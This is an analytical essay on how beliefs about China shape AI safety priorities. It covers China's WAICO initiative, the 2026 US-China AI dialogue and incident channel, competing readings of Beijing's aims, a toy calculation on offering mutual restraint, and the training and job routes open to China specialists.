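The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an example of what a view limited to the United States and China misses. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), published two months earlier, describes how Beijing was moving from building infrastructure abroad to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that a Council makes decisions, which a Secretariat carries out, and can admit observers and set up working groups.

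WAICO promises to build its members' AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, partly through open-source projects, and to support the UN's work on AI and development. The agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of these three priorities would limit a dangerous model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

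Some of the benefits look modest. Chatham House reports that China plans about 5,000 training places, through centres linked to groups such as the African Union, ASEAN and BRICS, a forum of large emerging economies. That is fewer than 80 per country across the African Union and ASEAN alone. Cheap open-weight models are probably a bigger attraction, though Chatham House notes that their appeal would fall if Beijing limited downloads.

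Eight more countries signed within weeks. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half the world's land and population. Their populations add up to roughly 3.3 billion, or two-fifths of the world's people, and China accounts for more than 40% of that total. Of the ten emerging powers that Carnegie chose for its 2024 study, only Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are on SESEC's list. India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing.

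A researcher who knew only Washington and Beijing could explain why China founded WAICO and why the United States stayed out, but other countries' choices don't simply follow from which of the two they are closer to. India's World finds no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among the founders, yet the United States has designated three of them, Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan, as major non-NATO allies, a status that eases military cooperation. Serbia, another founder, and Georgia, which signed later, are official candidates for European Union membership. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) places all 29 founders in the Global South, a label that does little to explain why Serbia joined and Nigeria didn't.

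India is the most important country absent from WAICO. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, and raises the concern that India will isolate itself. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* treats India's decision as an example of the strategic choices countries now face. Kapoor and Saad emphasise that India doesn't yet have AI capabilities of its own but is wary of depending on anyone else's. An American partnership is one alternative, and ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* proposes closer cooperation on "trusted" AI. But India also wants to depend less on American companies, so its absence from WAICO doesn't mean it has joined an American camp.

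None of these explanations is enough by itself. Brazil also wants technological independence and resents the power of large technology companies, yet it signed. India has a disputed border with China, where soldiers from both countries died in 2020, and this must have mattered a good deal. But Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei have maritime territorial disputes with China, and all three joined. To explain the difference, a researcher would need to know how Vietnam manages its relations with China, how much Brazilian exporters depend on Chinese buyers, and who in Delhi made the final decision.

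The Gulf is also divided. Oman is a founder, but its richer neighbours stayed out. The simplest explanation is that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates need American chips for their data centres and didn't want to annoy Washington. That may be right, but neither government seems to have given a public reason, and both have close commercial ties with China. Interviews in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would be more useful here than another analysis of American export rules.

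The officials whom governments chose as signatories offer some evidence of what those governments wanted. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member*. Both choices suggest an interest in public services and growth rather than in security. Vietnam's representative at a ceremony on July 31 was more junior, the acting head of its embassy in Beijing, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. That could reflect caution towards Washington or only a scheduling conflict, and a specialist on Vietnam would know whom to ask.

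These governments gave up little by signing. In November, China became the first member to ratify the agreement, which then had 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Beijing has so far shown that it can attract signatures for WAICO, but SESEC considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The ratification debates should provide better evidence of what each country expects in return. Kenya's will be easy to follow in English, but Brazil's will be in Portuguese and Indonesia's in Indonesian, and few people who study AI governance abroad can read either language.

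## How beliefs about China shape the field's priorities

Many people in AI have firm views about what China will do without having studied the country. The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says people around the industry have often told him that they weren't China experts, and then defended American strategy with a claim about China. He sets out an argument he often hears:

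1. The United States must slow AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

Whether AI could escape human control is mostly a technical question that people can judge without knowing anything about China. Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on American politics, how far behind Chinese developers are, and how much damage losing the lead would do. Judging the claim that China won't slow down requires the most expertise on China.

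The claim that China won't slow down can mean that it won't slow down first, or that it would refuse even if the United States offered to slow down too and let Chinese inspectors check. The first is almost certainly true, and the United States won't go first either. The conclusion drawn from the claim follows only if the second is also true. Judging that requires knowing who in Beijing would consider the offer, what they want from AI, and what they fear.

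Thompson asked his experts whether American developers were in a prisoner's dilemma with China. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so forecasting Chinese behaviour would be useless unless the two sides could enforce a deal or punish cheating later. The four-step argument implies instead that the United States would gladly slow down if China did, which makes the situation a stag hunt, or assurance game. Each side's best move then depends on what it expects from the other, and a mistaken belief about the other side can keep both racing when neither wants to.

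### Policies that depend on the argument

Of the field's priorities, proposals for a joint slowdown depend most directly on beliefs about China. A researcher who thinks Beijing would refuse any offer will probably work on safeguards at American companies or on protecting the American lead, while one who thinks Beijing might accept has good reason to work on treaty design and inspections to verify a pause. This is why groups that want a halt, such as MIRI, collect Chinese officials' remarks about losing control of AI.

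Export controls depend on more detailed beliefs. If China won't slow down voluntarily, Washington can try to slow it by withholding chips, as it has done since 2022. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, states that in late November the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy, under licence, was the second-tier H200. On November 16 the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

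US export controls on chips make the most sense if Chinese leaders want the kind of AI that needs the best chips and China can't soon make those chips itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. But Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to work even harder to make China self-sufficient in chips. An expert on Chinese industrial policy would also want to know whether companies chose not to order H200s or officials told them not to, as officials did with an earlier Nvidia chip in 2025. If officials are keeping orders down to create a market for Chinese chips, the low orders don't show that the controls are working.

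Limits on open-weight models raise a similar problem. Shortly before a conference in Wuzhen in early November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Party-owned Global Times. The article contrasted the order with Microsoft's decision to offer DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers. The order keeps DeepSeek off those agencies' computers, but anyone else can still download its models.

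A law that stopped American companies from publishing model weights would have much larger effects, and its value would depend on whether Chinese models stayed available abroad. If Chinese companies kept publishing weights, users would switch to their models, which already include the best open ones. If Beijing restricted foreign downloads, as agencies reportedly discussed in summer 2026, the American law would do far more to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

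Of the field's priorities, funding for dialogue depends least on whether China would slow down, because talks can be useful without an agreement. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that official talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, argued for sustained contact and described shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. People who take part in dialogues naturally think well of them, but one can accept that talks yield information without trusting Beijing.

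### Four readings of what China wants

**China is racing to AGI.** Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" in how seriously he thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot call AGI their goal, and executives at other developers discuss self-improvement on calls with investors. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI. Liang's remarks are better evidence than a press release because he didn't expect the public to read them, though founders have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own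 improvement without people.

Nearly all of this evidence is about companies, and the Chinese state could either help them or hold them back. Chorzempa also says Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. If he is right, an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too, because they would have less to copy. That weakens the claim that the United States can't slow down alone. It would also mean Chinese developers have no solution of their own ready if the Americans fail to find one.

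**China treats AI mainly as an industrial tool.** Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to help a great many industries, and cited the AI Plus plan. He said Americans interpret every breakthrough and accident as a sign of whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan still called AI "far and away" the technology those leaders care about most, although Thompson's heading above the quotation describes it as one of many bets.

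RAND researcher Kyle Chan took a similar view in an interview that the blog New Savanna (2026) summarised in May. He said Beijing wanted cheap models for food delivery, hospitals and factories, and wasn't "AGI-pilled" (convinced that everything depends on reaching AGI). Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard go further in a forthcoming paper. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, they argue that American talk of a race has obscured the real contest over how widely each economy uses AI.

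Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, takes a position between Chan's and Chorzempa's. She finds that Chinese scientists do expect human-level AI but think it will need experience of the physical world, whereas Silicon Valley expects software to improve itself rapidly. China has strong manufacturing but too few chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but less manufacturing. Qian suspects that each side imagines the kind of AGI its own strengths would produce, so neither can easily recognise what the other is building.

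**China increasingly shares the concern about extreme risks.** In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee, which sets policy for years ahead, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project called this the first direct reference in such a high-level document to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content, but added that nobody yet knew what the system would look like. A month later, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluded that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

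The evidence has grown since then. TC260 made loss of control a governing principle in 2025, and Xi raised it in Shanghai in July 2026. He had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session that January, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. There is less evidence of money and staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies limited resources as a weakness of CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad.

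Educated Chinese people can be optimistic about AI even when their leaders are concerned. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published in China Brief, surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 7.5% believed the harms could outweigh the benefits. The survey is now old, and students don't make policy, though many officials and engineers come from these two universities. Students who expect AI to do good overall may also want strict precautions against a small chance of disaster.

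**China uses the language of safety for political control.** China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways, and the CAC's rules on chatbot content strongly support this view. Singer and Sheehan (2025), however, argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders judge the country's technological abilities and economic position. If leaders tighten control when they feel strong, Chinese companies' recent progress should bring stricter rules, though not necessarily against the dangers that worry foreigners.

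Most of these readings are compatible because they describe different people and institutions. Liang can want AGI while the State Council wants AI in factories, and a standards committee can worry about agents that disobey while the CAC removes political content. The readings do conflict over whether China's leaders have made AGI a national goal and whether they talk about safety only to justify censorship. Judging by their plans and speeches, the leaders probably want industrial gains and are somewhat afraid of the technology, while at least two companies want AGI.

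Each reading suggests a different response to an American offer of mutual restraint, if it is true of the people who would decide:

| Reading | Probable response |
|---|---|
| Racing to AGI | Refuse, or accept and cheat |
| Industrial tool | Accept limits on the largest training runs, but not on chips or ordinary uses |
| Concern about extreme risks | Accept if Chinese experts can check American compliance |
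| Political control | Sign general principles and resist inspection |

### How opinion moved between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 many specialists would have said that Beijing wasn't pursuing AGI and had only begun to think about extreme risks. By autumn 2026 they were less sure of both. Thompson writes that certainty about AGI is weakening, mainly because of what companies say and publish. Official warnings have also become more frequent and specific, and some specialists, such as Paul Triolo, now take China's safety community more seriously.

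The question has also reached people whose main interest is American competitiveness. In September 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington group that works to keep the United States ahead in technology, published a piece under the title *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

These two shifts in opinion have opposite effects on the four-step argument, because more ambitious companies are less likely to stop by themselves, while more worried leaders are more likely to stop them. Someone who has noticed only the leaked transcript, or only Xi's speech, will have changed their mind in the wrong direction or by too much. Circumstances have changed as well as opinions. A Chinese company risked little by talking about AGI when its models were far behind, and such talk means more now that the best Chinese models trail by months.

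### When a better estimate would change the decision

A small calculation shows when research on China is worth paying for. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the United States can offer mutual restraint. If China reciprocates, the United States gains 3, and if China doesn't, it loses 1. If it makes no offer, it gains and loses nothing. With *p* as the chance that China reciprocates, the offer is worth

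3*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

Suppose one well-informed specialist puts the chance at 10% and another at 40%. The offer is worth −0.6 on the first estimate and +0.6 on the second. A decision-maker who trusts both equally would use the average, 25%, at which the offer is worth nothing. Research that showed which specialist was right would be worth 0.3 on average, because half the time it would lead to an offer worth 0.6 and half the time it would prevent a bad one.

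If the specialists say 40% and 70% instead, they disagree by just as much, but the United States should make the offer whichever of them is right. If they say 5% and 20%, it should not make the offer. In both cases, finding out who is right wouldn't change the decision.

The threshold rises with the possible loss. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that if China reached superintelligence first, it could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience. Someone who believed that might put the loss at 27 instead of 1. The offer would then be worthwhile only if the chance of reciprocity exceeded 27/30, or 90%, and no specialist could be that sure of a foreign government's secret decisions. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security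 experts find the idea hard to accept. Much of the apparent disagreement about China is therefore about weapons and technology, which better knowledge of the Politburo wouldn't settle.

Inspections lower the threshold. If American monitors could detect cheating within weeks, the loss might fall to 0.2, and the offer would be worth making at any probability above about 6%. Good verification therefore partly replaces good forecasts, since a country that can catch cheating quickly has less need to predict it.

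Export controls affect both the chance that China reciprocates an offer of restraint and the loss if it doesn't. Suppose the chance is 30%, the loss is 1, and the offer is worth 0.2. Tighter controls might widen the American lead and halve the loss to 0.5, but they might also persuade Beijing that the offer is a trick to keep China behind. If the chance of reciprocity fell to 20%, the offer would still be worth 0.2. If it fell to 12%, the offer's value would be slightly negative. Whether controls help or hurt the case for restraint depends on how Chinese officials interpret them, which a specialist who talks to those officials may be able to find out.

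The example leaves out partial compliance. It also treats the decision as a single large bet, when a government could start with a low-risk step and watch the response. The 2026 talks were mostly about steps of this kind.

### The 2026 talks

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The first talks were in New York in September. Beforehand, the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The delegations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles.

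Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI talks as part of consultations on the economy and trade, so the officials who negotiate tariffs were also handling AI. To predict the outcome, it would help to know how much those officials had consulted the CAC or the science ministry, which know much more about AI.

Xi then visited Washington. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

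The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. An American who took the name literally could conclude that Beijing had agreed to discuss machines smarter than people, when it had agreed to discuss AI. The dates also differed slightly, with the White House promising the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government promising it "in" November.

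Some people in Beijing seem to have wanted more than a hotline. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone close to the Chinese negotiators in its post *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The source said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The post suggests that they first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have a say. The post is a good guide to ideas in circulation, though it doesn't represent China's negotiating position.

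American officials gave mixed signals before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. On November 10, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters there had been technical-level conversations but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

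Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined them. Trump also said that day that he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation to control or suppress AI.

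On November 20, Bessent described the most concrete result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he applied this both to "any" military decision and to "major" military actions, so it is unclear whether smaller decisions are covered. Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement on all major military operations would be a real extension of that commitment if both governments believe they made one.

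It is unclear whether the formal dialogue due by November took place. On November 24, five days after the summit, Caixin still described it in a caption as set for that month. In the accompanying column, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session since. They may have treated the conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue, held a session quietly or missed the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

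The talks therefore provide little evidence about whether China would slow down, because nobody offered to slow down in return. They are evidence against the cruder belief that Beijing refuses to discuss losing control of AI with Americans. The clearest public rejection of restraint came from Trump. A Chinese official could repeat Thompson's four steps with the countries swapped and quote Trump in support of the third.

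An agreement to keep talking and set up a hotline requires almost nothing of Beijing, so it is consistent with all four readings of China. More demanding commitments would be better evidence of which reading is right. A government that mainly wanted to look responsible could accept an incident channel but would probably avoid a binding list of what to report. If Beijing pressed for such a list, or sent an alert that embarrassed a Chinese company, the case that its leaders fear extreme risks would be much stronger.

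### Interests and disagreements

This expertise matters even if governments act on their interests, because officials still have to work out what those interests are. Rubio said in November that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest, and he is probably right. But a Party that values control above almost everything could regard an uncontrollable AI as a threat to its rule, or it could decide that falling behind the United States was the greater threat. To find out which view is winning, researchers have to know who is arguing for each and whether Xi listens to them.

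The November chip restrictions support the objection better. The Commerce Department announced them amid a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that involved Nvidia's former chief executive. Bessent had disagreed with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions, but said afterwards that everyone in the administration was committed to following the president's instructions. No new finding about China's aims seems to have contributed to the decision. Specialists probably have more influence on matters that leaders leave to officials, such as the definition of an incident. They can prevent mistakes there, because the Chinese and American glossaries already define "loss of control" differently.

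The objection also applies less to the research field than to governments. A foundation choosing between work on verification and work on American competitiveness acts on what its staff believe about China, because it has no national interest to follow. Graduates choosing a research topic also act on their beliefs about China. If foundation staff and graduates got the idea that China won't slow down from people who say they aren't experts, a few conversations with specialists could redirect a good deal of money and work.

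Specialists disagree, though some of their disputes are only apparent. Chorzempa is talking mostly about companies and Sheehan about political leaders, so both can be right. Because other disagreements are real, it is overconfident to state flatly that China won't slow down.

Specialists could make their disagreements more useful by estimating how likely Beijing is to accept particular offers within a year, such as a limit on the largest training runs with inspections in both countries. The question "Is China serious about AI safety?" is too vague to guide a decision. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of China specialists for such estimates and published the answers. If nearly all of them answered 5%, funders would have good reason to move money away from treaty design. If the answers ran from 10% to 40%, the next grant should probably fund research to narrow the range.

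## Training, jobs and career choices for country specialists

Many of the Americans who could judge which offers would be acceptable to Beijing learned about China when it was easy to study there. In the 2018–19 academic year, 11,639 Americans studied in China for credit, according to the *China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026) from Open Doors, an annual count of student exchanges. The number fell to 211 in 2021–22, when China's borders were almost closed, and had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023–24. In *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), scholars and former officials working with the US-China Education Trust, a Washington nonprofit, warn that the United States will be critically short of such experience within a decade as today's specialists retire.

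### Fewer students of China

Americans are still interested in studying abroad. In 2024–25, 313,824 did so, 5% more than a year earlier, according to Childs (2026) in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*. Some who would once have gone to mainland China probably now go to Taiwan, which received a record number. Hong Kong hasn't replaced the mainland, as it received 485 Americans in 2023–24, down from 2,314 five years earlier, according to Open Doors' *Hong Kong Fact Sheet 2025* (2026).

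China's leaders cite much larger numbers. In 2023 Xi Jinping set a target of bringing 50,000 young Americans to China, which Xinhua said the country had reached early. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Michelle Ng, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he invited 100,000 more over five years. But most visits under the 2023 initiatives last one to three weeks, which may persuade a student to take up Chinese but is too short to teach anyone to read a draft regulation. USCET doesn't expect these visits to produce specialists directly in the near future.

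Fewer Americans are learning Chinese in the United States, too. 80,000 Hours still cites a 2013 count of about 61,000 university enrolments in Chinese. The Modern Language Association (MLA), which runs the enrolment census, counted 53,069 in 2016, according to Pinyin.info's *MLA undercounts enrollments in ‘Chinese’ classes*, and about 46,000 in 2021. The true numbers are probably slightly higher, because the MLA doesn't combine related entries for Chinese as it does for Arabic. Slator's *US Language Course Enrollment Declines* reports that colleges also offered 105 fewer Chinese programmes.

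There don't seem to be any newer results, although the MLA's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* says the association planned to start gathering data for its next report in fall 2024. Pinyin.info's *US postsecondary enrollments in Chinese trending down* mentions anecdotal evidence of a steeper fall since 2021.

Politics probably explains only part of this decline. Total enrolment in foreign languages fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, the largest drop the census has recorded, according to Language Magazine. Enrolment in Arabic, which a Gulf specialist would want, fell by 27.4%, while enrolment in Korean rose by 38.3%, according to Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023). French also lost students, so its enrolment was still about three times that of Chinese.

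European numbers are harder to find. According to China Daily's *China attracts 380,000 international students* (2026), 61.1% of the foreign students in China in 2024–25 came from Asia, and Africa sent the next largest group. Europeans can therefore make up at most half of the remainder, or about 74,000, and the real number may be much smaller. A consultant quoted in Times Higher Education's *Asian and African students flock to China for STEM degrees* says foreign students are moving from language and culture to engineering. This shift could help future safety researchers, but it is less useful for people who want to follow the CAC.

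American public funding has shrunk as well. Title VI of the Higher Education Act funds university centres that study particular regions and the Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships, which 80,000 Hours recommends to American students. In 2024 Congress provided about $86 million for Title VI and a related overseas programme, to cover every world region. In September 2025 the Education Department told universities that it wouldn't continue the centres' grants or the fellowships for the coming year. It isn't clear how much of the funding has been restored.

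The government has also suspended most of the programmes that used to pay for study in mainland China, including Fulbright, the Boren Awards and the Critical Language Scholarship. In *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow's China Experts* (Council on Foreign Relations), Rosie Levine, who runs the US-China Education Trust, and political scientist Rush Doshi proposed that Trump and Xi restore these programmes at their September 2026 summit. Two weeks after the summit, Michelle Ng still listed all three as suspended.

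Some American states have gone further. A Florida law restricts universities from accepting grants from, or forming partnerships with, seven "countries of concern", including China, according to ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024). USCET reports that such laws have led public universities to cancel study trips and ban orders of Chinese books and datasets. USCET promotes exchanges, and the American embassy in Beijing paid for its report, so it has reason to present the shortage as serious. But the fall in student numbers comes from a separate count and is large enough to worry people with no stake in exchanges.

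### What it costs to learn Chinese

The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, estimates that an English speaker needs about 2,200 class hours to speak and read Chinese at a professional level, compared with 575 to 600 for French. At 25 class hours a week, Chinese takes 88 weeks and French takes 24, not counting homework.

Most of the cost of language study is the time it takes. In its older guide, 80,000 Hours puts a university language course in China at $300–500 a month and living expenses in Beijing or Shanghai at about $1,200 a month, or $30,000–34,000 over 20 months. These courses usually offer only about 15 class hours a week, so a student would need another ten with a private tutor to keep to the 88-week schedule. At the guide's price of $10 an hour, tutoring adds nearly $9,000. These prices are several years old and have probably risen, though living in a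 smaller city such as Xi'an would roughly halve the basic costs. An engineer who gave up a job in London or San Francisco would lose far more in salary than the course costs.

Teaching English or winning a scholarship can pay for time in China. English teachers there typically earn $15,000–30,000 a year with free accommodation, and some work only four hours a day, according to 80,000 Hours. The best-known scholarships are Schwarzman, which fully funds a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua University, and Yenching, at Peking University, which offers more humanities courses. Both are very competitive. 80,000 Hours says about 20% of all American students in China are Schwarzman Scholars, but this must be out of date. A fifth of the 1,749 American students there would be about 350 people, and the programme admits fewer than 200 a year from all countries.

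Someone who began an 88-week Chinese course at the end of March 2025 would be finishing it now. In that time, TC260 has published two new versions of its safety framework, 38 countries have signed up to WAICO, and Moonshot has launched Kimi K3 and its successor. The student's Chinese would still be useful, as would an understanding of how the CAC relates to the Party, but anything they had learned in early 2025 about what particular models could do would be out of date. It therefore makes sense for someone starting from nothing to learn the language first and leave most of the technical study until shortly before applying for jobs.

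People can also aim for less than full professional Chinese. 80,000 Hours estimates that an efficient learner can hold a conversation after six to 18 months of full-time study, but needs at least several years to learn the written Chinese used in business. It doubts that everyone needs the written language. That advice is still sound, because AI is now much better at translating documents than at replacing conversation in person. Specialists still have to read well enough to check a disputed word, but that takes less study than learning to write a formal letter.

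### The main jobs

The table lists what the main jobs require. It draws mostly on guides by 80,000 Hours, which hasn't studied China posts in Western governments in detail.

| Job | Chinese | Technical knowledge | Citizenship | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank analyst | A strong advantage, especially reading | Enough to judge claims about models and chips | American for the few posts that need a clearance | Mainly Washington and London |
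| Researcher at a risk-focused group | Essential for work on Chinese sources | Good knowledge of severe AI risks | Seldom matters | Mainly Britain and the United States |
| US government official | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | American, often with a clearance | Washington or an embassy |
| Translator | Excellent reading | The vocabulary of machine learning and law | Seldom matters | Anywhere |
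| Policy staff at a Western AI company | An advantage | Enough to work with engineers | A work permit | Mainly San Francisco and London |
| Safety researcher in China | Needed to settle in and advance | A strong research record | Open to foreigners | Mainly Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou |
| Policy adviser at a Chinese AI company | Fluent, including writing | Some, often with legal training | Chinese is an advantage | China |
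| Researcher at a Chinese think tank | Fluent, including writing | A computing degree is preferred | Chinese, in practice | Mainly Beijing and Shanghai |

Think tanks offer the clearest route for someone who writes well and wants officials to read their work. Experts from CSET, CNAS and GovAI have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The usual background is a degree in international relations, Chinese studies or security studies. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese think tanks prefer people with a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to humanities graduates, and the strongest candidates also have a postgraduate degree in public policy from a university such as Tsinghua. Most Chinese think tanks belong to the state in some way, so their researchers have more direct access to ministries than most analysts in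 Washington have to US government departments.

Risk-focused groups such as GovAI give researchers more freedom to study questions that officials haven't yet asked, but they expect newcomers to propose and run projects with little direction. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how many full-time China staff these groups can afford, and suggests volunteering or contract work as a way in. There is also plenty of AI safety writing to translate, but few employers will pay someone to translate it full-time. Some translators combine contract work with advising publishers, as happened with the Chinese editions of *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, two books on AI risk.

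AI companies in the United States and Britain seldom advertise policy jobs that focus on China, partly because they fear bad press or political trouble. A specialist usually has to join in a broader role and add China work to it, such as predicting how Chinese officials will react to an announcement. In China, Tencent and Alibaba have research institutes that speak for them on policy, and DeepSeek has advertised for an "AGI Legal Counsel". 80,000 Hours warns that some of these jobs may look good for the world while mostly helping the company, and that outsiders can't easily tell which ones have management's support.

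### A political scientist and an engineer

Suppose two people want to enter the field. One is a political scientist who reads Chinese and wrote a thesis on provincial regulators. The other is a machine-learning engineer who has never been to China.

A political scientist who specialises in China can be useful at once by reading filings, drafts and speeches that colleagues can't. But a think tank that works on frontier AI will soon ask whether a new Chinese model is dangerous. To answer, the specialist has to understand what a safety test measures, why a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and how much computing power a training run takes, but doesn't have to be able to build a model. Several months of courses and a small project, such as repeating someone else's test on an open-weight Chinese model, would probably be enough to start. This training can be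 done from home, but the knowledge will need frequent updating.

The engineer can also start straight away, because anyone can download Chinese models and much of the technical research is in English. An engineer who tested each new Kimi or DeepSeek model within days of its release would provide testing that the US government has complained of lacking. But the engineer can't say why the company skipped a test, or whether a regulator will require it next year. A decent answer requires knowledge of the institutions and some Chinese contacts, and getting both without an interpreter takes the 88 weeks of language study.

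The political scientist can therefore learn to cover both halves of the subject sooner, but the engineer can still be the better hire. A group with four China scholars and nobody who can run a test should hire the engineer and leave the reading to the scholars. The engineer may be wise to skip the full language course, spend a few months studying the institutions, and work with a colleague who reads Chinese. The engineer also gives up much more pay than the political scientist to take a research job, but can return to industry if the job ends.

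### Time in China and security clearances

Time in China makes someone a better specialist, but it can close off some of the jobs where specialists have the most influence. US officials need a security clearance to handle classified information, and normally only citizens can get one. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, can make a clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours says that a background in China, "and possibly even just visiting", could rule people out of some Western government jobs, though it heard this second-hand and doesn't name the jobs.

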